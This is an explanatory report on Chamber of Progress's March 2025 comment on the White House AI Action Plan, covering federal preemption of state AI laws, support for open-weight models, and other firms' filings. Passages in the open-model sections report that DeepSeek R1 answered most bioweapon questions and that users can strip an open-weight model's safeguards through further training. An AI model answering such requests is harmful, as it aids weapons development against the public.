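# Chamber of Progress's March 2025 comment on the White House AI Action Plan

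## Who filed the comment, what it answered and what it contains

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan, the national AI policy plan it published on July 23, 2025. Chamber of Progress, a US trade association that technology companies fund to argue for policies in their common interest, submitted a comment that March. By secondhand report, Chamber of Progress made three main requests. It asked for federal preemption of state AI laws, meaning that federal law would displace state law on the same subject. It asked the government to support open-source AI, a loose name for models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It also asked the government to treat training AI on copyrighted works as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's permission.

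### The organization

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google lobbyist and former press secretary to Senator Joe Lieberman, founded Chamber of Progress in November 2020 and announced it in March 2021. He is its chief executive. The group is based in McLean, Virginia, and has the US tax status of a business league. The Washington Times (2021) reported that at its launch the group called itself "center-left" and listed Amazon, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Uber among its corporate partners.

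On its National Law Review profile page, *Chamber of Progress*, the group still calls itself a "center-left tech industry policy coalition" and "not just another business group". It described itself more plainly in an earlier comment to the Justice Department on competition in AI, as "a tech industry association" that supports policies for a more inclusive country.

Chamber of Progress's corporate backers in March 2025 have to be inferred. Amazon and Google were partners when it launched, and Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) counted both as members in August 2025, along with Apple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Amazon and Google were therefore very probably partners when the comment was filed. The status of Meta, Facebook's parent company, is less clear. Currier, who keeps a blog on copyright, reposted a news article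 that lists Meta, Google and the image generator Midjourney, all facing copyright suits, as "past or current" backers and names the chipmaker Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz as current funders. A repost is weak evidence, and "past or current" does not establish whether Meta was a backer in March 2025. Chamber of Progress does not disclose how much its corporate donors give.

The group says its partners have no vote or veto over its positions, and that it sticks to its principles when they disagree. Critics dispute its independence. Sarah Miller, as executive director of the American Economic Liberties Project, called it an "astroturf group", meaning a corporate campaign that presents itself as a grassroots movement. In emails leaked to Politico in 2021, a Google public affairs employee asked colleagues to help find candidates for a job at Chamber of Progress and mentioned "regular communication"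 between Google and the group.

None of this contradicts the claim as worded, because a rule about votes and vetoes concerns only formal control. A partner who dislikes a position can still stop paying. A better test would be a case in which the group took a position against the interest of its main funders. Its 2021 support for raising corporate taxes is at least one possible case. However, it opposed the union drive at an Amazon warehouse in Alabama, as well as California's efforts to reclassify rideshare and delivery drivers as employees, which would have raised costs for partners such as Uber.

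The AI comment cannot show whether partners hold a veto over the group's positions, because Google, a partner, wanted much the same thing on at least two of the comment's reported requests. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance*, Google's own filing called for preemption of state AI laws and for data to remain accessible for AI training. When the group's principles and its partners' interests agree, the group would take the same position whether or not partners had a veto.

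### The request for information

The comment answered a request for information (RFI), a notice in which a federal agency asks the public for views without proposing a rule or having to answer the replies. The RFI stemmed from Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on January 23, 2025. The order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Mintz, 2025) and gave the president's advisers 180 days to develop an action plan. That period ended on July 22, and the plan was released the next day.

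The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared on February 6 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) National Coordination Office formally issued it on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). This is why some replies, such as the March 11 letter from TechNet (2025), another technology trade association, were addressed to the National Science Foundation although the White House was the intended reader.

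Mintz described the request as open-ended, but noted that it listed data centers, hardware and chips, open-source development and procurement among its topics of interest. The White House had therefore invited views on support for open-source AI. Chamber of Progress's call to override state laws also fitted the plan's stated purpose, which, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, was to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". That wording implies that some requirements are too burdensome without specifying which, so it gave a trade association that wanted fewer state rules a very good opportunity to name them.

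The comment period closed on March 15. On March 21, Mintz reported 8,755 comments, and on April 24, OSTP published 10,068. White House (2025) presented the volume as a sign of Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. Before publication, NITRD removed duplicates, submissions that did not respond to the request, and proprietary, copyrighted or sensitive personal material. It also attached a disclaimer that the responses do not represent the government's views.

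The total says little about the company in which Chamber of Progress found itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract recommendations from all the submissions and put them into a searchable database. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counted 9,313 submissions from individuals, about 93% of the total. More than nine in ten of those were extremely short, without substance and negative in tone, and around 95% related to AI and copyright, many of them to the effects on artists. IFP picked out 721 submissions, those from organizations, as most likely to contain substantive policy ideas. The whole exercise yielded 4,784 recommendations, which IFP sorted by topic, with some recommendations under more than one:

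| Topic | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 |
| Security | 721 |
| Talent and education | 662 |
| Evidence of risks | 605 |
| Government procurement | 476 |
| Basic science | 462 |
| Export controls | 194 |
| Open-source AI | 156 |

The table leaves out two of the three most popular topics, "standards & regulation" and "data & IP", for which IFP's analysis gives no count. Preemption and fair use would most naturally fall under these topics. Open-source AI accounted for only about 3% of the recommendations. On copyright, Chamber of Progress was addressing an administration that had just received thousands of hostile comments from individuals, though officials probably did not give a short angry comment the same weight as a trade association's legal argument.

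When a federal agency makes a rule, it generally has to consider the public's comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can set the rule aside if it does not. A request for information (RFI) creates no such duty, so OSTP could adopt Chamber of Progress's suggestions, ignore them or do the opposite without giving the group legal grounds for complaint.

A request included in the AI Action Plan would still not have been law. The privacy professionals' association IAPP contrasted the plan with three executive orders that the White House released alongside it, which covered "woke AI" in the federal government, data center permits and AI exports. Unlike the plan, the orders bind federal agencies, within the limits of presidential power. A request in the comment therefore needed at least two steps to gain legal force, first inclusion in the plan and then an order, a statute, an agency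 decision or a court ruling.

### The comment

The best outside evidence of the comment is a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025). *The People Have Spoken* reviewed 45 of the responses in depth, including Chamber of Progress's, which it placed in a group of six industry associations with the AI Alliance, Business Roundtable, the Business Software Alliance, the Global Data Alliance and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a separate organization that speaks for American business in general, but the two names are easy to confuse. Senator Amy Klobuchar once told Chamber of Progress that it was "really the tech companies' Chamber of Commerce". Chamber of Progress also made a filing in October 2025, which is separate from the March comment.

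Searches found no copy of the March comment, so its exact date, signatory, length and order of recommendations are unconfirmed. The wording of the three reported requests is also unconfirmed, as is whether the comment made any others. These details could be checked in the official record, where NITRD lists the responses by document number, respondent and file name.

Findings about whole groups of respondents are a poor guide to what Chamber of Progress's comment says. Carvão and colleagues found that industry put innovation, global competitiveness and regulatory preemption first, while civil society stressed equity, accountability and democratic safeguards. But it is unclear which of these groups includes Chamber of Progress in their figures. For the full set of 10,068 responses, they had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sort each respondent into Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil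 Society, and told it to put every trade association in Civil Society, whatever industry it represented. In that part of the analysis, a lobby group for Google and Amazon would therefore be grouped with universities and civil rights organizations. IFP treated industry associations as a separate type and found that they tended to focus on infrastructure and deregulation, though any given association may have differed.

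The in-depth sample includes separate responses from Amazon, Google, Meta, Uber and Andreessen Horowitz, each of which has at some time been a partner or funder of Chamber of Progress. An official who measured support for preemption by counting filings would have counted some of these companies' interests at least twice.

Two of the three reported requests concern subjects that many other comments also raised. Jenner & Block's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a law firm's survey of the comments, lists copyright and the burden of multiple state AI laws among the common themes. The others were AI's effect on jobs, the progress of Chinese AI companies and the need for more energy. The online journal Just Security found similar themes in a smaller set of filings, along with export controls, national security and the domestic use of AI. If Chamber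 of Progress's comment differed from the rest, it was probably more in its arguments or emphasis than in its subjects.

### Export controls, energy, safety testing and government purchasing

Other respondents covered much more than state laws, open models and copyright. The AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all addressed export controls, but with different aims. Anthropic wanted to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China and proposed agreements between governments to close the loopholes, according to Just Security. Google was mainly concerned about costs to American companies. It asked that new rules, especially the Biden-era AI diffusion rule on exports of advanced chips, not put "disproportionate burdens" on US cloud providers. OpenAI asked the government to update the same rule, as TechTarget reported, and to develop a strategy to promote the adoption of American AI abroad.

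The three companies' energy proposals differed mostly in detail. Anthropic set a target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027 and warned that developers might otherwise move model training to authoritarian countries. OpenAI proposed special zones, with tax incentives and partial exemptions from environmental review, to attract private money into data centers and transmission lines. Google asked for consistent federal and state incentives to strengthen the grid.

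They differed more on safety testing. Anthropic wanted to keep the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body for testing AI models, and establish it in law so that the government could quickly assess whether new models could be used in biological or cyber weapons. Google wanted private labs and the intelligence agencies to work together on security threats, but opposed mandatory disclosures that might reveal trade secrets or model designs. OpenAI proposed a looser, voluntary partnership between companies and the government, perhaps through a "reimagined" institute. TechNet's position was more about regulation than testing. According to Axios's summary, it wanted any new regulation to build on voluntary standards such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

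Of the four subjects, Meta's requests are known only for government purchasing. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reported that Meta urged federal agencies to use open models wherever possible. Meta publishes such models, so the advice also promoted its own products. OpenAI called the government's use of AI "unacceptably low" and wanted it to waive or streamline some compliance requirements for pilot programs. Anthropic proposed auditing every federal workflow that AI could improve.

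The table below compares these requests. A dash means that the accounts named above include no request from that organization on the subject, though its filing may contain one. For Chamber of Progress and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the dashes reflect missing information and are not evidence of a narrower agenda.

| Organization | Export controls | Energy | Safety testing | Government purchasing |
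|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | Update the diffusion rule | Special zones for data centers and power lines | Voluntary partnership with government | Fewer compliance hurdles for pilots |
| Anthropic | Stop chip smuggling | 50 more gigawatts by 2027 | Federal tests for national security risks | Audit of federal workflows |
| Google | Lighter burden on US cloud providers | Incentives for the grid | Joint evaluation of security threats | Buy and adopt AI, without duplicate agency rules |
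| Meta | – | – | – | Use open models wherever possible |
| TechNet | – | – | – (voluntary NIST standards) | – |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | – | – | – | – |

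## The request to override state AI laws

Chamber of Progress reportedly asked for federal preemption of state AI laws, which can range from barring a few rules for the largest AI developers to ending nearly all state regulation of AI. It is unconfirmed which state laws the group had in mind, whether Congress or the president was to act, and what federal rules, if any, would replace the state ones. These details determine how far such a request goes, and other filings from March 2025 differed widely on them.

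### How preemption works

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution puts federal law above state law. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that federal law can displace state law when the two conflict or when Congress intends to be the sole regulator of a field. Congress can also ban certain state laws explicitly in a statute, which lawyers call express preemption.

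Conflict and field preemption both depend on an existing body of federal law, and the United States had no general AI statute in March 2025. A company that wanted relief from state AI laws therefore needed express preemption, which Congress can enact under its power over interstate commerce. Andreessen Horowitz relied on this power in its own filing, which Carvão and colleagues quote, arguing that the market for AI models is national and "directly implicates interstate commerce".

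A president has no power to override state AI laws, so the AI Action Plan could not cancel any of them. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law through its regulations, but only with authority from Congress. In the plan, the president could tell agencies to look for such authority, to sue states, or to attach conditions to grants where the grant program allows them.

### What other filings asked for

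According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), OpenAI asked the administration to consider giving AI companies "big and small" some relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to their models. Google asked for preemption of state laws "that would affect frontier AI models", the most capable ones. Meta wanted preemption to prevent the "unworkable regulatory environment" it expected from divergent state laws.

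Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also backed preemption. Carvão and colleagues found that it combined this position with support for voluntary, risk-based frameworks. The association describes its members' companies as among the world's largest "developers and deployers" of AI, and preemption for developers alone would do little for a member that only uses AI. The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, asked for a national standard that preempts state laws, chiefly to help startups with limited resources.

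It is unconfirmed whether TechNet wanted preemption as well as voluntary standards. The position of the Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics and technology companies, is also unconfirmed.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills pending in state legislatures at the end of March 2025 and argued that preemption could eliminate them instantly. Only broad preemption could do that. Google's proposal would have affected only bills that dealt with frontier models.

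### The example of Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect in March 2025, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care, among other things. If a Denver employer bought a tool to screen résumés, the act would have required the tool's developer to document its known risks of discrimination. The employer would have had to assess the tool's impact, tell applicants about it and offer rejected applicants a way to appeal.

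The table below shows how each request would probably have affected these duties. The effects are inferences because the filings were policy arguments, not draft statutes.

| Request | Developer of the tool | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: relief in exchange for access to models | Exempt if it gives access | Still bound |
| Google: preemption for frontier models | Exempt at most if the tool runs on a frontier model | Still bound |
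| Meta: preemption of divergent state laws | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| Business Roundtable: preemption with voluntary frameworks | Exempt | Exempt |

Google's version would have fit Colorado's act poorly because the act regulated tools by their use, regardless of how powerful the underlying model was. If a court read "affect" broadly, the developer of a tool built on a frontier model would have been exempt from the act while a competitor with an older, simpler program remained subject to it, though either tool can discriminate against an applicant. If a court read the word narrowly, the whole act would have survived. The two broad versions would have left applicants with ordinary anti-discrimination law but without the notice or the appeal, unless a federal rule provided them.

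Like industry, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had called on Congress to preempt state AI laws such as Colorado's own, as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute pointed out in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. Polis objected that Colorado's act would impose a "complex compliance regime" on every company that builds or uses AI.

Colorado lawmakers first delayed the law. Then, on May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notice to consumers, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original act, but no court had ruled. The suits may have hastened the change, though Polis had doubts about the law before they were filed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group,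 complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The Denver employer will still have duties. Colorado's draft rules take effect on January 1, 2027, and provide for "meaningful human review". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

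### Industry, civil society and the case for state laws

Carvão and colleagues called preemption "a defining fault line between industry and civil society", based on the 45 responses they read closely. They quoted or cited several large technology companies, venture capital investors and trade associations, but the only civil society organization they quoted on the role of state legislatures was the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

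Their computer analysis of all 10,068 responses cannot settle the question. A language model gave each response up to two of six "worldviews", such as "Accelerationist" or "Public Interest AI", none of which is defined by a view on preemption. Two models agreed on about 85% of the worldview labels in a trial, which shows some consistency but not that the labels were right. After the model discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or vague, 16 remained in Big Tech, 249 in Small Tech and 9,318 in Civil Society. The Civil Society group included the trade associations, so the sorting blurred the distinction that the close reading had found.

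Carvão and colleagues list Chamber of Progress's filing among the 45 but never quote it. They name the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Business Roundtable and the Business Software Alliance as trade associations that "champion federal preemption", but not Chamber of Progress. Their study is therefore consistent with the secondhand account of Chamber of Progress's request but does not confirm it.

EFF argued that state legislatures "have begun to grapple with questions of fairness and legal compliance". Congress had not passed comparable rules, so preemption would have stopped the legislatures that were addressing these questions. A coalition of advocacy groups developed this argument in letters opposing a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In the letter published by the National Consumer Law Center (2025), the coalition noted that attorneys general from all 50 states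 had warned Congress about the use of AI to harm children, including through sexual abuse material. It added that many of them, including Alabama's, wanted to enforce their own states' laws and that the moratorium would stop them.

The coalition probably overstated this point. According to the R Street Institute, the moratorium covered laws that specifically target AI, so attorneys general could still have used general laws against fraud or discrimination. But they would have lost the rules written for problems that general law handles poorly, such as when an applicant never learns that software rejected them.

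The best argument against the moratorium was that it would have "virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and replaced it with nothing", as the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, wrote. This objection is much weaker if Congress enacts comparable federal protections at the same time. A fair judgment of Chamber of Progress's request therefore depends heavily on what federal rules, if any, it proposed.

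Industry replied that the cost of complying with many different laws falls hardest on small firms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) told senators that 25% of small business owners were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns. The figure covers such concerns in general, so it does not show how many of those owners would adopt AI if state laws disappeared.

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so most of the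 estimated savings would disappear if adoption did not speed up. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number of laws is a better measure of the burden than the number of bills, and it is still large for a firm that sells in every state.

### The moratorium and the Action Plan

Searches found no statement by Chamber of Progress on the moratorium, the Action Plan's funding language, the December 2025 executive order or the March 2026 recommendations. Its reported March 2025 request does not show that it supported any of them, since a group can favor preemption and still reject a particular version.

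The House passed the moratorium on May 22, 2025, as part of a budget bill. It would have made Colorado's act unenforceable against developers and employers for ten years. A Senate version would have applied the moratorium to states that accepted new money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet access.

Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its main advocate, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed during the final round of votes, and Blackburn joined a bipartisan amendment to remove the moratorium.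 The amendment passed 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed.

Three weeks later the administration published the AI Action Plan, which took up the idea in weaker form. In a passage quoted by the Insights Association, a trade group for market researchers, the plan told agencies with discretionary AI funding to "consider a state’s AI regulatory climate" when awarding money, and to limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections*, called this flirting with "back-door preemption". The plan pressured states but did not legally preempt their laws. A state could keep its law and risk losing funding, and companies in that state still had to obey the law.

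### From the December 2025 order to the end of 2026

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. That effort produced no statute either. On December 11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some BEAD money. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reported that agencies could also consider making discretionary grants conditional on states not enacting AI laws that conflict with the president's goals.

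The order went further than the Action Plan by assigning government lawyers to challenge state laws, but their success depends on judges. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Supporters also saw a limit to the order. In *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised Trump but called it essential that Congress make a national policy permanent. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite it.

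On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, quoted the central one: Congress should preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and create one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones". Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* listed what states would keep, including laws against fraud, protections for children and consumers, zoning for AI infrastructure and rules for their own use of AI. Existing regulators, not a new agency, would handle oversight, according to Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026). These exceptions make the proposal narrower than the moratorium, but "undue" is open to interpretation. Colorado's original act, for example, could count as a consumer protection or as an undue burden.

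On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more limited draft bill that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have stopped states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have replaced at least some state requirements with federal ones.

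On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried another way to preempt state AI laws by seeking comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent the two conflict. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their rules for businesses that use AI, so the bill would not help the employer in Denver. Of the March 2025 requests, Google's is the closest to this bill.

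As of late 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws, and Democrats will take control of the House in January. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that changes its preemption clause to a floor, which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that protect people more. Jung (2026) had argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise. A floor may be necessary to win Democratic votes, but companies would still have to follow every stricter state law, which they had asked the federal government to spare them.

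## The request to support open-source AI

Chamber of Progress reportedly asked the White House to support open-source AI, but the reasons it gave are unconfirmed. The best guide to them is a letter it sent to the Justice Department in July 2024, after a workshop on competition in AI.

### The 2024 letter

In the letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that competition depends on having many foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on. It wanted "both open and closed" models, and wrote that researchers and developers can build on open ones. It warned that "excessive licensing requirements, rigorous mandatory compliance audits, or high financial penalties" would create barriers for smaller firms. It also asked Congress to fund a national computing resource for researchers.

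The group offered thin evidence for its claim that the prospect of civil penalties deters venture capitalists from investing in AI startups. It cited a 2019 Copia Institute report about investment under US rules favorable to internet intermediaries. That is at best an analogy, since hosting other people's posts carries different risks from releasing an AI model.

On misuse, the group argued that regulators should consider marginal risk, the danger a new technology adds to what already exists, and respond with targeted measures. It cited the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, who had noted that much of the harmful content AI might generate was already online.

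The letter calls for more open and closed models, a position that suited Chamber of Progress, whose partners have included sellers of closed models and investors in open ones. The letter's example of industry helping researchers is Claude, Anthropic's closed model. The letter therefore supports open models without favoring them over closed ones, and the March 2025 comment may have done the same.

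### Open-source and open-weight models

A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights, the parameters it learned in training. "Open-source" is a stricter term. In software it means that anyone may use, study, change and share the code for any purpose. For AI, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, expects developers to release their code and detailed information about the training data as well as the weights.

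Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that Meta calls its Llama models open source, but that the initiative says Meta's restrictions on their use disqualify them. The AI Alliance (2025), a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits, thought it was too early for a formal definition. In its filing, "open" meant that the weights are public under a license that permits research and commercial use.

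Safety is another reason to distinguish "open-weight" from "open-source". CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* uses "open-weight" because community review generally makes open-source software more secure, whereas users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with minimal effort.

Chamber of Progress used the term "open source models" in 2024 without defining it. It probably meant the looser definition, since the strict one would have excluded Llama and most other well-known open models from its request.

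### Four kinds of support

Many respondents wanted the government to support open models, but they had at least four different policies in mind.

The first is to avoid licensing or liability rules aimed at the release of models. No federal law required a license to publish a model in March 2025, so this was mostly a request to keep the law as it was. Meta urged the government to resist pressure to restrict open models, according to PYMNTS. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, preferred measures against particular harms over general limits on models. Google went further on liability and wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". That would also protect closed developers, but it would matter most to open ones, who cannot see what their users do. States can also impose liability, so a company that wanted full protection would have needed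 federal preemption of state laws as well.

The second is to keep export controls off published weights, which the Commerce Department can do without Congress. As *The Open Weight Paradox* explains, the Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 also controlled certain closed weights, but excluded models whose weights are public. Meta, Mozilla and the AI Alliance were therefore defending an existing exemption. IBM wanted the government to focus its controls on "hardware, not AI model weights", according to Axios (2025). Anthropic reportedly asked for export limits on certain model weights, but this is unconfirmed. Limits on closed weights alone would be compatible with what Meta wanted.

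The third policy is government use of open models, which the White House can promote through purchasing guidelines. The AI Alliance asked it to tell agencies "not to prefer proprietary models" and to prioritize open ones whenever feasible. The second request goes beyond neutrality to a preference for open models, which closed developers would have more reason to oppose. Mozilla hoped that state and local governments would adopt open models too, to save money and avoid dependence on one vendor. It cited a McKinsey report in which 60% of decision-makers said open-source AI cost less to implement than proprietary tools. Mozilla collaborated on that report, and the figure does not show how much a government agency would save.

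The fourth is public computing power for researchers, chiefly through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot program led by the National Science Foundation. The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR permanent, but Congress would have to pass it. This was probably the least controversial of the four. The AI Alliance and Microsoft supported the bill, and Mozilla and IBM supported the program. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, paired investment in NAIRR with "promotion of an open AI ecosystem" in its filing (CDT, 2025). But public computing power helps open models only indirectly, since researchers can also use it to study other kinds of AI.

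The table shows which of these policies each organization is known to have requested. A dash means no request is known. The entry for Chamber of Progress comes from its 2024 letter.

| Organization | No rules aimed at release | No export controls on open weights | Government use | Public computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | No "excessive" licensing, audits or penalties | – | – | Yes |
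| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Mozilla | Targeted rules only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Alliance | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | – | Yes | – | Yes |

Chamber of Progress probably repeated its two earlier requests in March 2025. It may have added the others because the debate had changed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a strong open-weight model, and policymakers in Washington had begun to discuss open models as part of the competition with China.

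Some respondents wanted more than these four policies. IFP found requests for direct funding of open models and for a national repository of models and datasets. It also found requests to evaluate the risks of open models and define responsible ways to release them, so not all recommendations about open-source AI were for fewer rules.

### Commercial interests

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can give models away and benefit when other companies build on them. Meta argued in its filing that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race and let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer responded that the filing omitted researchers' use of Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. It also said that Meta and OpenAI were both using DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well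 known.

Mozilla presents openness as a defense against monopoly. It is much smaller than the leading AI companies, and open models let it build products without depending on those companies. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, argued that free models pressure closed developers to lower their prices. This is plausible, and it gives closed developers good reason to dislike open models.

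Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, reported in its March 2025 filing that DeepSeek's R1 had answered "most biological weaponization questions", even when the intent was clearly malicious. It acknowledged that R1 was not itself a direct national security danger, but cited the result as a reason for its proposed federal tests to cover models "released onto the open internet". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics including David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

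According to an unconfirmed report, OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one in its March 2025 filing. That position would suit OpenAI, which sells closed models and also publishes an open one. A spokesperson told Axios in July 2026 that OpenAI sees open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but the company had not said how that framework would work. An OpenAI strategist called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in the most advanced models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responded that this view misunderstands how markets create value, and recommended a mix of open and proprietary models, much as Chamber of Progress had in 2024.

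Later that month, more than 200 companies and organizations signed Microsoft's letter in favor of open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Signatories included Meta, Mozilla, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Chamber of Progress. Several of Chamber of Progress's past or present backers signed, so the group's absence is probably weak evidence of its views.

Anthropic published its own statement instead. According to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, Anthropic opposed a ban on open weights but wanted mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model. The firm considered Anthropic's demands, which included chip export controls, close to a ban. That is an exaggeration, because a model that passed the tests could still be published. But the tests would probably be harder for open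 developers to pass, because unlike closed developers, they can't promise to monitor their users and fix problems after release.

### Access, scrutiny and the problem of recall

Supporters and critics of open models agree that developers lose control of a model once its weights are published, but disagree about whether the benefits of release outweigh that loss. Microsoft and the other signatories conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which rejects a simple choice between open and closed, adds that users can bypass built-in safeguards by training the model further.

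In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which run on servers Anthropic controls. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for every customer worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No government could have forced such a shutdown of a model that people had already downloaded, which is a serious disadvantage if the model is dangerous. But any hospital or small business that relied on Anthropic's models lost access overnight, while a downloaded model would have kept running.

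Defenders also argue that openness improves security, because outsiders can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) maintains that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. But the comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks, because responsible users install the corrected version of a flawed program, while an attacker who wants a model without safeguards will keep the old one.

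Microsoft and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter also argue against prohibiting open weights on the grounds that cyberattackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to new threats. But attackers can download the same models. They can also abuse closed models, although the developers of closed models can at least cut off the abusive accounts they identify.

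The use of AI in cyberattacks also weakens part of Chamber of Progress's 2024 argument, the point that harmful content is already online. That is a good reply to the fear that a chatbot will repeat such content, but much less so when attackers use a model to carry out the attack. The marginal risk test still makes sense, though its result depends on what is already available. An American open model that is no better than a Chinese one adds little danger, while the first open model with a new and dangerous ability could add a lot.

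According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, American models still lead in overall performance and Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. But CFG finds that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models dominate worldwide adoption of open-weight AI, so Meta's 2025 warning about Chinese standards was reasonable. Chinese models became popular without any American export controls on open weights, but such controls might have made them even more popular.

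### The Action Plan and later decisions

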